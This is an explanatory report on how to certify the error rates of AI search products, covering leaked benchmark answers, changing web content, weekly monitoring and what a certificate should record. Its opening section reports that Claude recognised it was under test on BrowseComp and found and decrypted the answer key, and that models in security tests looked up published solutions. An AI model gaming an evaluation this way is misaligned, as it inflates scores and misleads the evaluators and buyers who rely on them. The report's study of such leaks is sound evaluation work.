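A model tested with live search may find the test's answers online, a problem that closed-book tests don't have. Anthropic investigated this in March 2026 in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer. Anthropic found 11 questions that Claude had solved in unintended ways when several copies of it worked together.

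For nine of the questions, Claude came across the answers in places such as research papers that discussed the benchmark. For the other two, it searched for a long time without success, then suspected that the question came from a test and worked out which one. It found the encrypted answers online and wrote code to decrypt them.

Anthropic corrected the published scores in two ways. For the setup with several copies of Claude, it blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. Claude still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong instead, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%. For a single copy, three answers came from leaks, and Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions. That lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. A certificate therefore needs a rule, fixed before the test, for handling answers obtained through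 leaks.

Corrections of this size matter little for a score near 85%, but they can matter for a strict limit on errors. Suppose a tester records 38 errors in 1,000 questions, the most a 5% limit allows, but the model found leaked answers to nine questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Without those answers, it would have made 47 errors, and the upper bound on its error rate would be about 6%.

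There may also have been more leaks than were caught. Anthropic's first detection system missed all of these cases and three on Humanity's Last Exam. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has reported similar behaviour in security tests, where models looked up published solutions to the challenges.

Testers usually respond to leaks with a blocklist of sites the model may not read. Anthropic publishes its blocklists in the Opus 4.8 card, and Google's label for Humanity's Last Exam mentions one. But a blocklist makes the tested configuration slightly different from the product, which has no such restriction, and it can't cover leaks that nobody has noticed. Writing new questions for each test avoids most leaks, but it costs more and works only until someone publishes the questions.

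### When the web changes after the test

The second problem is that pages available during a test may be gone a month later, and new ones will have appeared. Testing can also change the web. Anthropic noticed that some shopping sites automatically create a permanent page for each search they receive, so one AI agent's queries can leave traces that later agents find.

A tester can avoid this by using a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp-Plus, a 2025 version of the benchmark, replaces the live web with about 100,000 documents so that anyone can repeat the test under the same conditions. Its results are good for comparing models, but they can't show how often a live search returns stale or planted pages, which is among the main things a buyer needs to know.

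Recording the settings helps only partly. In OpenAI's search tool, the stored-pages setting doesn't select pages from a particular date, and the setting for how much search text reaches the model doesn't fix an exact amount. The older preview version of the tool ignores the stored-pages setting and searches live, so a tester who used it could unknowingly record the wrong configuration. OpenAI also scheduled two older search models to shut down on July 23, 2026, after which a certificate for either would apply to a model that is no longer available.

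The alternative is to keep testing. Suppose a tester certifies a product with an error rate of 5%, then asks it 200 new questions from the same pool every week. The tester should expect about 10 errors a week. If the tester investigates whenever there are 18 or more, and the error rate hasn't changed, chance will trigger an investigation in about 1% of weeks. If the true error rate doubles to 10%, the first weekly test has about a 70% chance of triggering an investigation, and there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the first two will. A smaller rise, such as from 5% to 6%, could go unnoticed for months.

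Even a closed-book certificate can expire this way, because the right answers to an unchanged model's questions can change. Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3.7 Flash's knowledge cutoff as March 2026, but warns that it may be January 2025 in some subjects. A closed-book certificate for facts that change would need an end date, perhaps a different one for each subject.

### What the certificate would have to record

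These problems add several entries to the six-item certificate. The table lists them with the changes that should trigger a new test.

| Record | Example | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning effort | A dated release at high effort | Either changes |
| Instructions | The full text given to the model | The text changes, starting with a small comparison |
| Search tool and settings | Tool version, optional or forced search, amount of text returned | Any of these changes |
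| Index and dates | Live web, November 2–13, 2026 | The search provider or ranking method changes, or weekly checks raise an alarm |
| Permitted and blocked sites | Open web, with a blocklist for the test | The product's permitted sites change |
| Behaviour when search fails | Tells the user and withholds the answer | The fallback changes |
| Questions | Source, subjects and date of writing | People start using the product for another kind of question |
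| Separate rates | Wrong answers, unsupported claims, fabricated citations and declined questions | The definition of error or the grader changes |

For the last row, the tester often doesn't need to collect new answers. If the tester has saved every answer with the text the model read, a new grader can mark those. The saved text also lets the tester find out whether a wrong answer came from a bad page or from the model misreading the page, which was rarely possible in the news audits.

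Companies change the instructions often, so a full test after every edit would be impractical. If a small comparison shows that very few answers differ, the tester can use the transfer bound instead of repeating the full test. For long answers, the tester also has to check the individual claims and citations, because two reports can reach the same conclusion but contain different mistakes.

A product's behaviour when search fails needs a separate test. The tester should leave the product as it is and make the search tool return errors or nothing. Testing the model alone is not a substitute, because the product's instructions and the presence of a tool can both change the model's answers. The test report should give the shares of questions the product declined and answered wrongly, and how often it failed to mention the outage.

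### Certifying the model, the product or both

The main reason to certify the bare model is that it costs less. One test of 1,000 questions covers a model that thousands of companies may build on, and the developer can repeat it exactly, because neither the web nor a search index affects the result. Graders need only compare short answers with an answer key. Buyers can also see from the certificate how well the model answers when it has nothing to read. But few people use the bare model, and its error rate may be a poor guide to that of the product they do use.

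Certifying the whole product covers what users care about, since it includes the search system, the instructions and the citations. But there are many products to test. Testing seven channels with search on and off takes 14 tests, or 14,000 answers at 1,000 per test. If the 7,000 answers with search contain three claims each, there are 21,000 claims to check against cited pages. At five minutes per claim, that is 1,750 hours, about a year's work for one person. An automated judge would greatly reduce the time, even if people checked a sample of its verdicts. The certificate could also lapse the next time the search provider changes.

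A company can reduce the cost by certifying only the configurations that many people rely on or in which mistakes are dangerous. For example, a hospital's medical assistant should get the full test before a tool that suggests meeting titles does.

Certifying both the bare model and the product takes the least work with paired testing, which uses the same questions for each. The work can also be split between companies. The developer is best placed to certify the model, while the company that chooses the search tool and writes the instructions can certify the product. The EU makes a similar division between providers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems. The developer's certificate would help companies choose a model to build on, but users of the finished product would need the product's certificate.
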